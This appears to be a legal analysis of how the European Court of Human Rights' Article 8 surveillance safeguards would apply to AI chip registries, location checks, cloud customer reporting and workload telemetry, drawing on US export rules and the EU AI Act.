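# European Court of Human Rights surveillance safeguards applied to the monitoring of AI computing power

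## The right to private life and the Court's lists of surveillance safeguards

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that European governments signed in 1950. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Court has used it to review laws on secret surveillance since 1978, when it ruled on a German wiretapping law in *Klass*. The Court has drawn up lists of what a surveillance law must contain, but it has never read Article 8 as a ban on secret surveillance. The lists come mainly from *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

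AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, to do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Governments want to monitor it because the chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms, so they are easier to count than software or know-how. A record of who holds the chips could show who can build the most capable systems and whether any chips have reached buyers that export controls are meant to exclude.

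Compute monitoring is any scheme in which a state, or a company acting under a legal duty, records who holds AI chips, where they are or what their holders use them for. No known ruling of the Court deals with such schemes, so any implications for them must be drawn by analogy from its cases about telephones, emails and undersea cables.

### Whom the Convention binds

The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. All 27 EU states belong to it, as do the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine, among others. The United States does not, so nobody can challenge an American chip-tracking law in Strasbourg. (A European state that asked Washington for the resulting records would be in a different position, since the Court treats the request for and receipt of foreign intercept material as acts of the receiving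 state.)

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the Convention that September. The principles the Court set out in the Russian case still apply to the remaining parties.

The European Union has still not acceded to the European Convention on Human Rights, although the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights describes accession as a legal requirement for the Union in *What does the EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights mean*. The obstacle has been the EU's own Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which found in its Opinion 2/13 that a first draft agreement was incompatible with the EU treaties, on eleven issues by the agency's count. Formal talks resumed in October 2020, and in March 2023 the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a revised text, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of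 Europe welcomed.

Foreign and security policy remained unresolved. In Opinion 2/13, the Court of Justice objected to letting the Strasbourg court review acts in this field that the Court of Justice could not review itself, and the negotiators postponed the problem. The European Commission nonetheless asked the Court of Justice on 21 November 2025 whether the revised draft is compatible with the treaties, according to *Between lights and shadows*, an article in the law journal Eurojus. In *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, written on 1 December 2026, Butler (2026) gives the hearing dates as 7–8 December and argues that the answer should again be no, because the treaty provisions behind the earlier refusal have not changed. Accession is therefore still pending, with no expected date. For now, a complaint about an EU-wide compute scheme could not be brought against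 the Union itself, only against a member state that helped to run the scheme.

### Article 8 and its three-part test

The first paragraph of Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The second lets a public authority interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law", pursues one of the aims the paragraph lists, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Here, an interference is any state act that limits the right and so needs justification.

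An interference is often easy to establish in a surveillance case. In *Weber and Saravia*, the Court found one even though the applicants could not show that anyone had listened to their calls, reasoning that a law permitting secret monitoring amounts to a threat of surveillance for everyone to whom it may apply. However, an applicant whose own country offers an effective remedy has to show that his personal situation puts him at risk of surveillance, according to *Terrorism Surveillance measures*, a summary that the Court's Registry updated in August 2025 and that does not bind the judges.

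**In accordance with the law.** A state needs some basis in its domestic law for what it does; an established practice is not enough. The law must also be accessible to the people it affects, be foreseeable in its effects, and contain guarantees against abuse. Lawyers call these further requirements "quality of law".

Accessibility was an issue in *Zakharov* because the Russian communications ministry had never put the annexes to its Order no. 70 in a generally accessible official publication. The ministry regarded them as technical, but they required mobile operators to install equipment that gave law enforcement direct access to all users' calls and kept no log of the interceptions. The Court held that annexes with that effect on users' privacy must be accessible to the public. It called the lack of official publication regrettable but did not pursue the point, because a ministerial magazine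 had printed the order and a private online database had reproduced it. By the same reasoning, a specification of what an AI chip must report about its user's activity would probably have to be public, even if its content was technical.

Foreseeability has a special meaning in secret surveillance cases. The law must be clear enough to show in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may resort to surveillance. It must also define how much discretion officials have and how they are to exercise it. It need not let people know when the police are about to tap their telephones, since they would then stop using them. The Court reasons that the risk of arbitrary use is obvious when a power is exercised in secret, and adds that the technology keeps getting more sophisticated.

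Surveillance must pursue a **legitimate aim**, and Article 8 allows only these: national security, public safety, the economic well-being of the country, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of the rights and freedoms of others. This condition rarely decides a surveillance case. In the German, Russian and British cases, the Court accepted the government's aims in a sentence or two. If a compute monitoring law named national security as its purpose, the Court would very likely accept that aim as quickly.

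When the Court decides whether surveillance is **"necessary in a democratic society"**, it leaves national authorities some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation. It described this margin as "fairly wide" in the German decision, "a certain margin" in the Russian judgment and "wide" in the British one. The Court has always warned that a system of secret surveillance meant to protect democracy may destroy it, so the judges must satisfy themselves that there are adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. They look at the nature, scope and duration of the possible measures, the grounds for ordering them, the authorities that approve, carry out and supervise them, and the remedies that national law provides.

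In *Big Brother Watch* the Court held that this latitude is wide when states decide what type of interception regime they need to protect national security, but narrower when they operate it. A government is therefore fairly safe from the argument that it should have no such system, but much less safe from criticism of how the system works.

In 2006 the Court still examined lawfulness and necessity separately. It first checked the German statute against its list of safeguards to decide whether it was lawful, then went through the contested provisions again, one by one, to decide whether they were necessary. This repeated much of the same material, such as the three-month limit on monitoring orders. In *Zakharov* the Court examined the two questions together, as it had in the British case *Kennedy* in 2010.

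The reason is that someone who challenges a surveillance statute without proof of a particular wiretap gives the judges no actual operation to weigh against an actual threat. The judges can assess little more than whether the statute would stop officials from using the power when they do not need it. The rules that would stop them are largely the same clear, detailed rules that make the law foreseeable. The Court therefore considers a law to be of sufficient quality only if it limits secret surveillance to cases where it is necessary.

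### The four rulings

The German case is the oldest of the four and the only one the government won. On 29 June 2006 a Chamber of seven judges ruled on "strategic monitoring", in which Germany's Federal Intelligence Service searched international satellite and radio-relay traffic for catchwords that might point to dangers such as an armed attack, terrorism or arms trafficking. Both applicants lived in Montevideo. Gabriele Weber was a journalist who investigated arms and drug trafficking, and Cesar Richard Saravia took messages for her when she travelled. *Weber and Saravia* is an admissibility decision rather than a full judgment, because the Court dismissed the privacy complaint as "manifestly ill-founded". A 1999 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court helped the government, because it had already found several of the provisions incompatible with the constitution and attached stricter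 conditions to their use.

The Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge formation that hears the Court's most important cases, decided *Zakharov* in 2015. The case concerned Russia's interception of mobile telephone calls. The law required a judge's approval except in urgent cases, but equipment on the operators' networks let the security services access any call directly. Roman Zakharov had sued his network operators in Russia and lost. The Grand Chamber reviewed the legislation itself and found a violation of Article 8.

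On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber delivered two judgments on bulk interception, the collection of all traffic on chosen routes for later filtering and searching. One of them, *Big Brother Watch*, joined three applications that campaign groups, companies and individuals brought after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American and British surveillance. The applications concerned the interception of internet cable traffic by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, under warrants from a government minister. The Court found that this regime violated Article 8, as did the separate rules under which British authorities obtained data from communications companies. Both regimes also violated Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, because they gave journalists' confidential material too little protection. The Court found no violation in the rules on receiving intelligence from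 foreign services.

The applicant in *Centrum för rättvisa*, the other judgment of that day, was a Swedish legal foundation that feared for the confidentiality of its correspondence. Sweden's National Defence Radio Establishment collected cross-border signals, for which it needed a permit from a special court. The court also heard a representative who defended privacy interests. A Chamber unanimously found no violation in 2018, but the Grand Chamber found one. The Swedish shortcomings were mostly in the later stages of surveillance, in the destruction of material, transfers to foreign partners and review after the event, whereas the British system lacked independent approval at the start.

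### The six Weber safeguards, and what Zakharov added

The German decision contains the list that later cases cite most. The Court had put it together in earlier cases on telephone tapping, among them Huvig v. France in 1990, and in paragraph 95 of *Weber and Saravia* it restated the list as the minimum content of an interception statute. The law should set out:

1. the nature of the offences that may lead to an interception order;
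2. a definition of the categories of people whose telephones the authorities may tap;
3. a limit on how long the tapping may last;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions to take when passing the data to other parties;
6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase recordings or destroy tapes.

All six safeguards concern what a statute says, not who checks that officials obey it. The Court did examine supervision and notification later in the German judgment, when it considered whether the surveillance was necessary. There it gave considerable weight to the G 10 Commission, an independent body that had to approve monitoring orders.

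In *Zakharov* the Court confirmed that the same six safeguards apply when the authorities intercept communications for national security as well as to investigate crime. It also examined the arrangements for supervising surveillance while it is going on, any mechanism for notifying the people concerned, and the remedies that national law offers. The Court reasoned that the target must not know about the surveillance while officials order it and carry it out, so he cannot defend himself and the procedure has to protect him. It considers it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise at these stages. Once the surveillance has ended, secrecy may no longer be needed, but a person who never learns of it has little chance of challenging it. The state must therefore either tell him afterwards or open the courts to anyone who suspects that the authorities have intercepted his communications,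 whether or not he has been notified.

### Why the Grand Chamber changed the list in 2021

The six items on the Weber list came from targeted interception, the surveillance of a named person, line or premises, usually in a criminal investigation. In 2006 the Court applied them to German strategic monitoring, which was bulk interception, and they already fit poorly. To find a "category of people" in the German statute, the Court had to accept anyone who took part in an international call over a satellite or radio link and used one of the catchwords, together with certain foreign subscribers whose lines the service could monitor deliberately.

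In *Big Brother Watch*, decided in 2021, the Grand Chamber said that the precedents no longer sufficed. It noted that the German decision and a similar British case, *Liberty*, were more than ten years old. In the German case, the government had told the Court that only about ten per cent of telecommunications travelled by the wireless routes open to monitoring. People had since moved much of their lives online, so an interception system of the same design now captured far more. Related communications data, meaning data about a message other than its content, such as sender, time, route and location, had grown just as markedly. Even when encryption hides what a message says, these data can still reveal who sent it and from where, and in bulk they allow an analyst to map a person's contacts and movements.

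The judges gave more weight to the fact that the Court had never expressly addressed, in the older cases, the different nature and scale of the surveillance involved. They said that bulk interception is generally directed at international communications, often those of people outside the state's territory whom the state could not monitor by other means. States use it mainly for foreign intelligence, counter-espionage, counter-terrorism and the early detection of cyberattacks, and less to investigate crimes already committed or being planned. The agency collects all the traffic on a route, rather than tapping a particular person's device, and runs selectors, or search terms, over it. A person becomes a target only when an analyst enters a strong selector, such as that person's email address.

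Because individuals come into view gradually, the Court described bulk interception as a process in four stages:

- the agency collects the traffic and keeps it for an initial period;
- it applies selectors, mostly by automated means;
- analysts examine what the selectors have picked out;
- the agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

Article 8 applies at every stage of surveillance, but the intrusion becomes more serious as the process continues. The Court does not consider collecting packets of data and immediately discarding some of them a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when an analyst studies information about a particular person.

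The Court found two of the six Weber safeguards "not readily applicable" at the outset of a bulk operation. A law cannot usefully tie the collection of cable traffic to the nature of an offence when the purpose is to discover threats that nobody has yet identified, or define the categories of people liable to interception when everyone whose messages travel along the cable is affected. The Court said much the same of reasonable suspicion, the rule in criminal cases that the authorities must have grounds to suspect the person they want to monitor. Bulk interception is preventive in principle, and it starts with no specific target and often no identifiable offence.

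This was the most contested step. Article 19, a free-expression organisation that intervened in the British case, argued that collecting people's communications without suspicion is inherently disproportionate, and that only targeted surveillance approved by a judge could be legitimate. The Dutch government said that requiring suspicion would make the intelligence services much less effective without giving individuals meaningful extra protection. It also thought the existing six safeguards were "future proof" and saw no need for new ones. Norway asked the Court to avoid absolute requirements altogether.

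Neither side got what it wanted. If one accepts, as the Court did, that a state may search for unknown threats, then the Dutch argument against requiring suspicion is hard to resist, because a service cannot suspect a person it has never heard of. That does not make the old list of safeguards sufficient. Requiring suspicion is the main thing that keeps surveillance away from people who have done nothing, so without it they need some other protection. The Court replaced it with more demanding procedures.

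The law must still set out the grounds on which the authorities may order bulk interception and the circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications. The Court found the other four Weber safeguards (duration, handling, transfer and erasure) "equally relevant". Supervision and review became more important, because bulk interception carries an inherent risk of abuse and the state will often be unable to disclose how its system works. The Court called these requirements end-to-end safeguards. The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and there must be supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards.

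### The eight criteria

Paragraph 361 of *Big Brother Watch* lists eight matters that domestic law must clearly define. The Court assesses the surveillance regime as a whole, so a weakness on one criterion does not always mean that the regime breaches Article 8. The right-hand column shows how each criterion relates to the older case law.

| What the law must define | Relation to the earlier safeguards |
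|---|---|
| 1. The grounds on which the authorities may order bulk interception | Replaces the nature of the offences |
| 2. The circumstances in which they may intercept an individual's communications | Replaces the categories of people |
| 3. The procedure for granting authorisation | Not among the six; the Court had examined it in *Zakharov* |
| 4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material | Keeps the rule on examination and use, and adds selection |
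| 5. The precautions to take when communicating the material to other parties | Unchanged |
| 6. The limits on the duration of interception and on storage, and the circumstances in which the authorities must erase and destroy the material | Merges the time limit with the rules on storage and erasure |
| 7. The procedures for supervision by an independent authority, and its powers to deal with breaches | Builds on the supervision that the Court examined in *Zakharov* |
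| 8. The procedures for independent review after the event, and the powers of the reviewing body | Builds on the remedies that the Court examined in *Zakharov* |

The new list changes the content of two of the six old safeguards, merges two others, and adds three headings about who approves surveillance and who checks it. Notification is not a separate heading. In a bulk system, many of the people affected live abroad and the agency may not know where they are, so the Court accepted that a remedy open to anyone who suspects interception can take the place of notification and may work better.

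The eight criteria are still the standard for bulk interception in the Registry's summary of August 2025, but the Court has also extended its surveillance safeguards beyond interception in the strict sense. According to the summary, it held in Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria (2022), and again in Škoberne v. Slovenia (2024), that similar safeguards must accompany laws under which telephone and internet companies retain their customers' communications data and the authorities access it in individual cases.

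## The chip registries and telemetry schemes under test

Proposals for compute monitoring differ mainly in what they record. A chip registry records who owns each chip, and location checks show roughly where the chip is. Cloud customer reporting identifies who rents computing power, while workload telemetry covers the computation itself. No Convention state is known to run any of the four in full. The most developed texts are American, since Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the largest cloud companies are American. A European legislature that wanted such a scheme would probably borrow from these texts, and some American rules already apply to data centres in Europe.

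### Chip registry

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each chip would have a unique identifier, and chip makers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer. Anyone with access could add up the entries to see how much computing power a company or country had, but the entries would not show what the chips were used for.

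Most registered owners would be companies, and they would know about the registry because they or their suppliers would file the reports. Sastry and colleagues recommend privacy-preserving methods, procedural safeguards and an exemption for small-scale computing for compute governance in general. They do not specify which agencies could search the registry, how long an entry would last, or how an owner could correct a mistake.

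*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, combines a chip registry with random inspections, because smugglers do not report their chips to a registry. In addition to the records kept in a database, inspectors would visit the premises of a sample of owners to check that the chips were still there.

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that is close to becoming American law, includes a power to keep such a registry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the bill offered on 28 June by the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of advanced data-centre chips in foreign countries, with the location and current end-user of each. To compile it, the Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.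 The requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record could include chips in a Frankfurt data centre but not identical chips in Ohio.

Huizenga's text sets no time limit for entries and assigns no outside body to supervise the record. It also carries over two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One keeps much of the information the Commerce Department collects confidential. The other exempts the department's decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of federal agencies, which would leave an operator with few obvious ways to contest an entry.

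The department already collects part of what a registry would contain. In November 2026 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file the required monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the fields: the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination and any further end users, the product and its classification, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. The list includes no serial number, so the reports count chips without identifying each one. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according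 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Location checks

The usual location check depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, or landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

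greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Frankfurt receives a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 7,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 78 milliseconds.

Real replies are slower than this because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The delay can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. Some radio links and newer hollow fibres are faster than ordinary glass, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit in the example to 900 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area to where their circles overlap, but the result is still a region, not a street address. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could answer from another machine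 close to the server.

The Chip Security Act began as a bill about such checks and became more flexible. The US Senate's 2025 text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The revised bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 extended the deadline to a year. Press accounts of this version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from the House committee on China, describes location verification as a requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls the bill light regulation that does not force manufacturers to adopt tracking technology or a remote off-switch.

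The wording of the bill supports the Korean account. Huizenga's June version allows four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements by an American company, or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks through a landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds good enough to show that nobody has diverted the chip.

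The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a European operator could face anything from a yearly letter to frequent electronic checks. It would not know which until the regulations were issued.

Operators would at least know that the checks existed, since the requirement would be public and they would have to cooperate with it. They might even know the dates. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the word "periodic" does allow audits that operators can predict.

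Nothing in the June text directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or physical changes to the hardware. The proposed regulations must explain how the scheme would work in countries with data privacy laws. The final rule may require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for verification or repair. The bill does not specify how long anyone may keep the results of a check. It also gives operators no way to appeal a wrong result, although the allowance for repairs would catch some simple faults.

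The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. The final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to pass the package. Enactment looked likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

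Whether the technology is ready is less certain. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

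Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence makes it plausible that a private company could run such a scheme. Data-centre operators install this monitoring software on their machines, and it sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. It can show where each chip is physically running, as Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* when it was still voluntary. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

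Nvidia has since removed that choice for some customers. Around the start of December 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States must use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or any penalty for refusing.

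For now, Nvidia requires this as a condition of doing business, but the law does not, so it isn't compute monitoring in the strict sense. That could change quickly if the Chip Security Act passes, because the US Commerce Department could accept the software as a permitted mechanism. Nvidia would then hold a record of where European companies keep their chips, and the US government would have a way to obtain it.

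### Cloud customer reporting

Customers can rent time on a chip from another continent, so knowing who owns it and where it is does not reveal who uses it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed to close this gap with checks modelled on those that banks carry out. The scheme would cover only very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the number of operations needed to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and reviewing it regularly. Cloud firms bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's total operations without looking at its code or data.

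A company above the threshold would have to supply its registration details, its directors and board members, and the general purpose of its computing. For key personnel and beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, the provider would record:

- full name and any aliases;
- date and place of birth;
- nationality;
- home address;
- the number of a government identity document.

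The provider would keep this information and report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile might include presence on a sanctions list, unclear funding or an unusually large request. It might also include "strong links to a country of concern", for example if a director currently holds a post at a research institution from such a country. The provider would also watch general patterns of use for signs that a customer who had bought capacity to run a model was training one. Providers would share information with one another to catch customers who split a large job among several firms.

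Customers would know about the identity checks because they would supply the answers. It is less clear whether they would learn that a cloud firm had reported them as high-risk. American banks are barred from telling customers that they have reported them as suspicious, and Egan and Heim do not specify in their list of requirements whether cloud firms would face the same ban. The list also includes no retention period for the records and no procedure for customers to dispute the high-risk label.

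In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers. Firms would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the IP addresses the customer connected from and the times of connection. They would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would have kept the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

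Firms would also have had to report separately to the department when they knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the training practices and type of chip, and the customer's cybersecurity. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for these reports, and no final version of the rule is known.

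A narrower form of customer checking did become law. In January 2026 a US rule in the Federal Register made "rigorous" customer checks a condition for certain exports to China. The company receiving the chips must screen out unauthorised remote users. Under the much broader November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

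That unit is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, this limit measures how much capacity a customer can use, regardless of how long the customer uses it.

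The rule works through suppliers, who are expected to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether a customer has Chinese or other restricted owners. American export regulations generally require companies to keep their records for five years. A data centre that refuses to provide this information puts its supply of chips at risk. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review describes the refusal less strongly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, a European data centre has a strong commercial reason to hand over information about its customers, even though it has no duty to report them to the US government.

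The legal basis of the rule is open to question. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a separate bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes this change of position and adds that the rule never defines "remote access". BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and may still amend the text.

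### Workload telemetry

The designs for workload telemetry range from a single number to a copy of the model. At the lightest end, a cloud firm or data centre reports an estimate of the total operations in a training run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days and keeps them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

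10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

The roughly 750 chips in the November rule would need about thirteen months to reach the same total. Such a figure shows a project's scale but almost nothing about its content.

The next level is data about how the machines behave, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects. According to NVIDIA (2026), the software continuously reports each processor's power use, temperature, activity, memory traffic and errors, and checks its firmware for tampering. Operators want this data to find faults and idle machines. An analyst could also use it to guess what kind of work is under way, since training a large model usually keeps many connected chips busy for weeks. Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines, so operators can see what it sends. The companies and individuals who rent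 those machines may not know about the monitoring unless the operator tells them.

More ambitious designs come from research on how states could verify a treaty on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, compares six approaches. Some use security features inside the chip, some use separate devices attached to it, and the rest rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that such systems need guardrails against abuse and that parts of the technology do not exist yet.

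*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes a way to limit what information leaves the data centre. A secure processor would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-evident enclosure, check the computation against agreed rules, and report whether the chip had complied. The processor would have access to a great deal of information, but the inspector would receive little more than a yes or no. Much depends on who writes the rules and who can update them, because the same processor could enforce different ones.

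The most far-reaching schemes let inspectors examine the model itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the training run, which the inspector would use to check that the run produced those weights. The chip could store a short digital fingerprint instead of the weights, and the check could take place in a facility that both sides trusted. Even so, someone has to process the training data, which may include personal messages or medical records. Shavit's plan also needs a way to track chips through the supply chain, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that inspectors did not know about.

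These are engineering designs, mostly for agreements between governments, and they contain far less law than the American export rules. The developer or operator would usually know about the monitoring. An international inspectorate, a foreign government or a domestic regulator might hold the data. Retention periods, independent supervision and the right to challenge a finding would depend on the treaty or statute that implemented the design. Two laws could therefore rely on the same device and differ in nearly everything the Strasbourg court examines.

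### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest European rule to workload telemetry. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Since August 2025, the developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The rule relies on the developer's own declaration and requires neither a device on the chip nor a report from the cloud firm. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and can later ask for a reassessment.

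The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the documents it has are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, it may evaluate the model and request access to it, including to its source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. European law therefore already provides for both a simple count of computing operations and, in limited circumstances, direct inspection.

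EU energy law separately requires data centres with an installed computing power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report each year to a European database on matters such as energy consumption, water use and waste heat. Aggregate figures are public, but those for individual sites are confidential. The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would place large data centres under security regulation. Neither measure requires a list of AI chips or of the customers who use them, and neither the EU nor the United Kingdom is known to keep a chip registry.

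### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | What the record contains | Whom it concerns | Who holds it and who may read it | Does the monitored party know? | Time limits, oversight and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Identifier, owner and transfers of each chip; in Huizenga's text, location and end-user | Mostly companies that make, sell or own chips | An international body in Sastry and colleagues' proposal; the US Commerce Department in Huizenga's text | Yes, if it files the reports; not necessarily if a supplier does | Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards in general terms; Huizenga's text has no time limit for entries, no outside supervisor and very limited judicial review |
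| **Location checks** | Result of a timed reply, an audit or a company's statement | Operators of data centres outside the United States | The operator, the chip company or the Commerce Department, depending on the mechanism | Yes | Time for repairs before a report; no retention limit or appeal in Huizenga's text |
| **Cloud customer reporting** | Identity, ownership and purpose; in some versions, home addresses, connection records and details of training runs | Large or foreign customers, with their owners and managers | The cloud firm; its chip supplier under the November 2026 rule; the government for some reports | It knows about the identity checks, but perhaps not about a high-risk report | Two years after an account closes or falls idle in the 2024 proposal; generally five years under US export rules; no appeal in Egan and Heim's list |
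| **Workload telemetry** | Total operations, machine behaviour, proof of compliance, or code, data and weights | Developers and operators; at the far end, possibly people whose data a developer used for training | The operator, Nvidia, a regulator or a treaty inspectorate | The operator usually does; its customers may not | Left to the law that adopts the design; the EU AI Act lets developers contest a model's classification |

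## Whether compute records engage Article 8, and which standard then applies

No government is known to have defended a compute monitoring law in Strasbourg. Anyone who wants to hold such a law to the surveillance safeguards has to argue for it in steps, roughly these:

1. The records concern somebody's private life, home or correspondence.
2. Collecting or keeping them is an interference, and the state is responsible for it.
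3. The monitoring is secret and in bulk.
4. So the law must contain the safeguards that the Court requires for bulk interception.

If the records do not involve anyone's private life, home or correspondence, Article 8 does not apply and the complaint fails. If they do, but the monitoring is open, the complaint is weaker because the measure must still pass the three-part test but may not have to meet all eight criteria.

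In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, decided on 17 February 2026, the Court repeated that the safeguards a surveillance technique needs depend on how far it intrudes on Article 8 rights, rather than on its technical definition. A government therefore cannot avoid the case law solely because it monitors chips rather than telephones, and calling a chip registry surveillance does not by itself mean that it needs the full set of safeguards.

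### Individuals, sole traders and companies

The objection to the first premise is that a chip registry lists machines, most of which belong to companies, and that a company has no private life. The strength of this objection depends on whether the record names a company or an individual.

Compute records about a named individual are likely to engage Article 8. The Court reads "private life" broadly when personal data are involved, in line with a 1981 Council of Europe treaty that defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable individual. The home addresses and dates of birth that Egan and Heim propose cloud firms collect clearly qualify. Even neutral facts can qualify if someone compiles them and uses them in ways the person would not normally foresee.

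Sole traders are in much the same position, because the Court does not exclude business dealings from private life. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), a woman at the Soviet embassy in Berne telephoned a Swiss businessman to order one of the hair-removal devices he imported. The federal prosecutor's office intercepted the call and added a card on him to its national security index, describing him as an embassy contact who did business with a certain company. The Court found that storing the card interfered with his private life. An entry showing that a freelance developer owns forty AI chips and naming the reseller that supplied them is a similar record.

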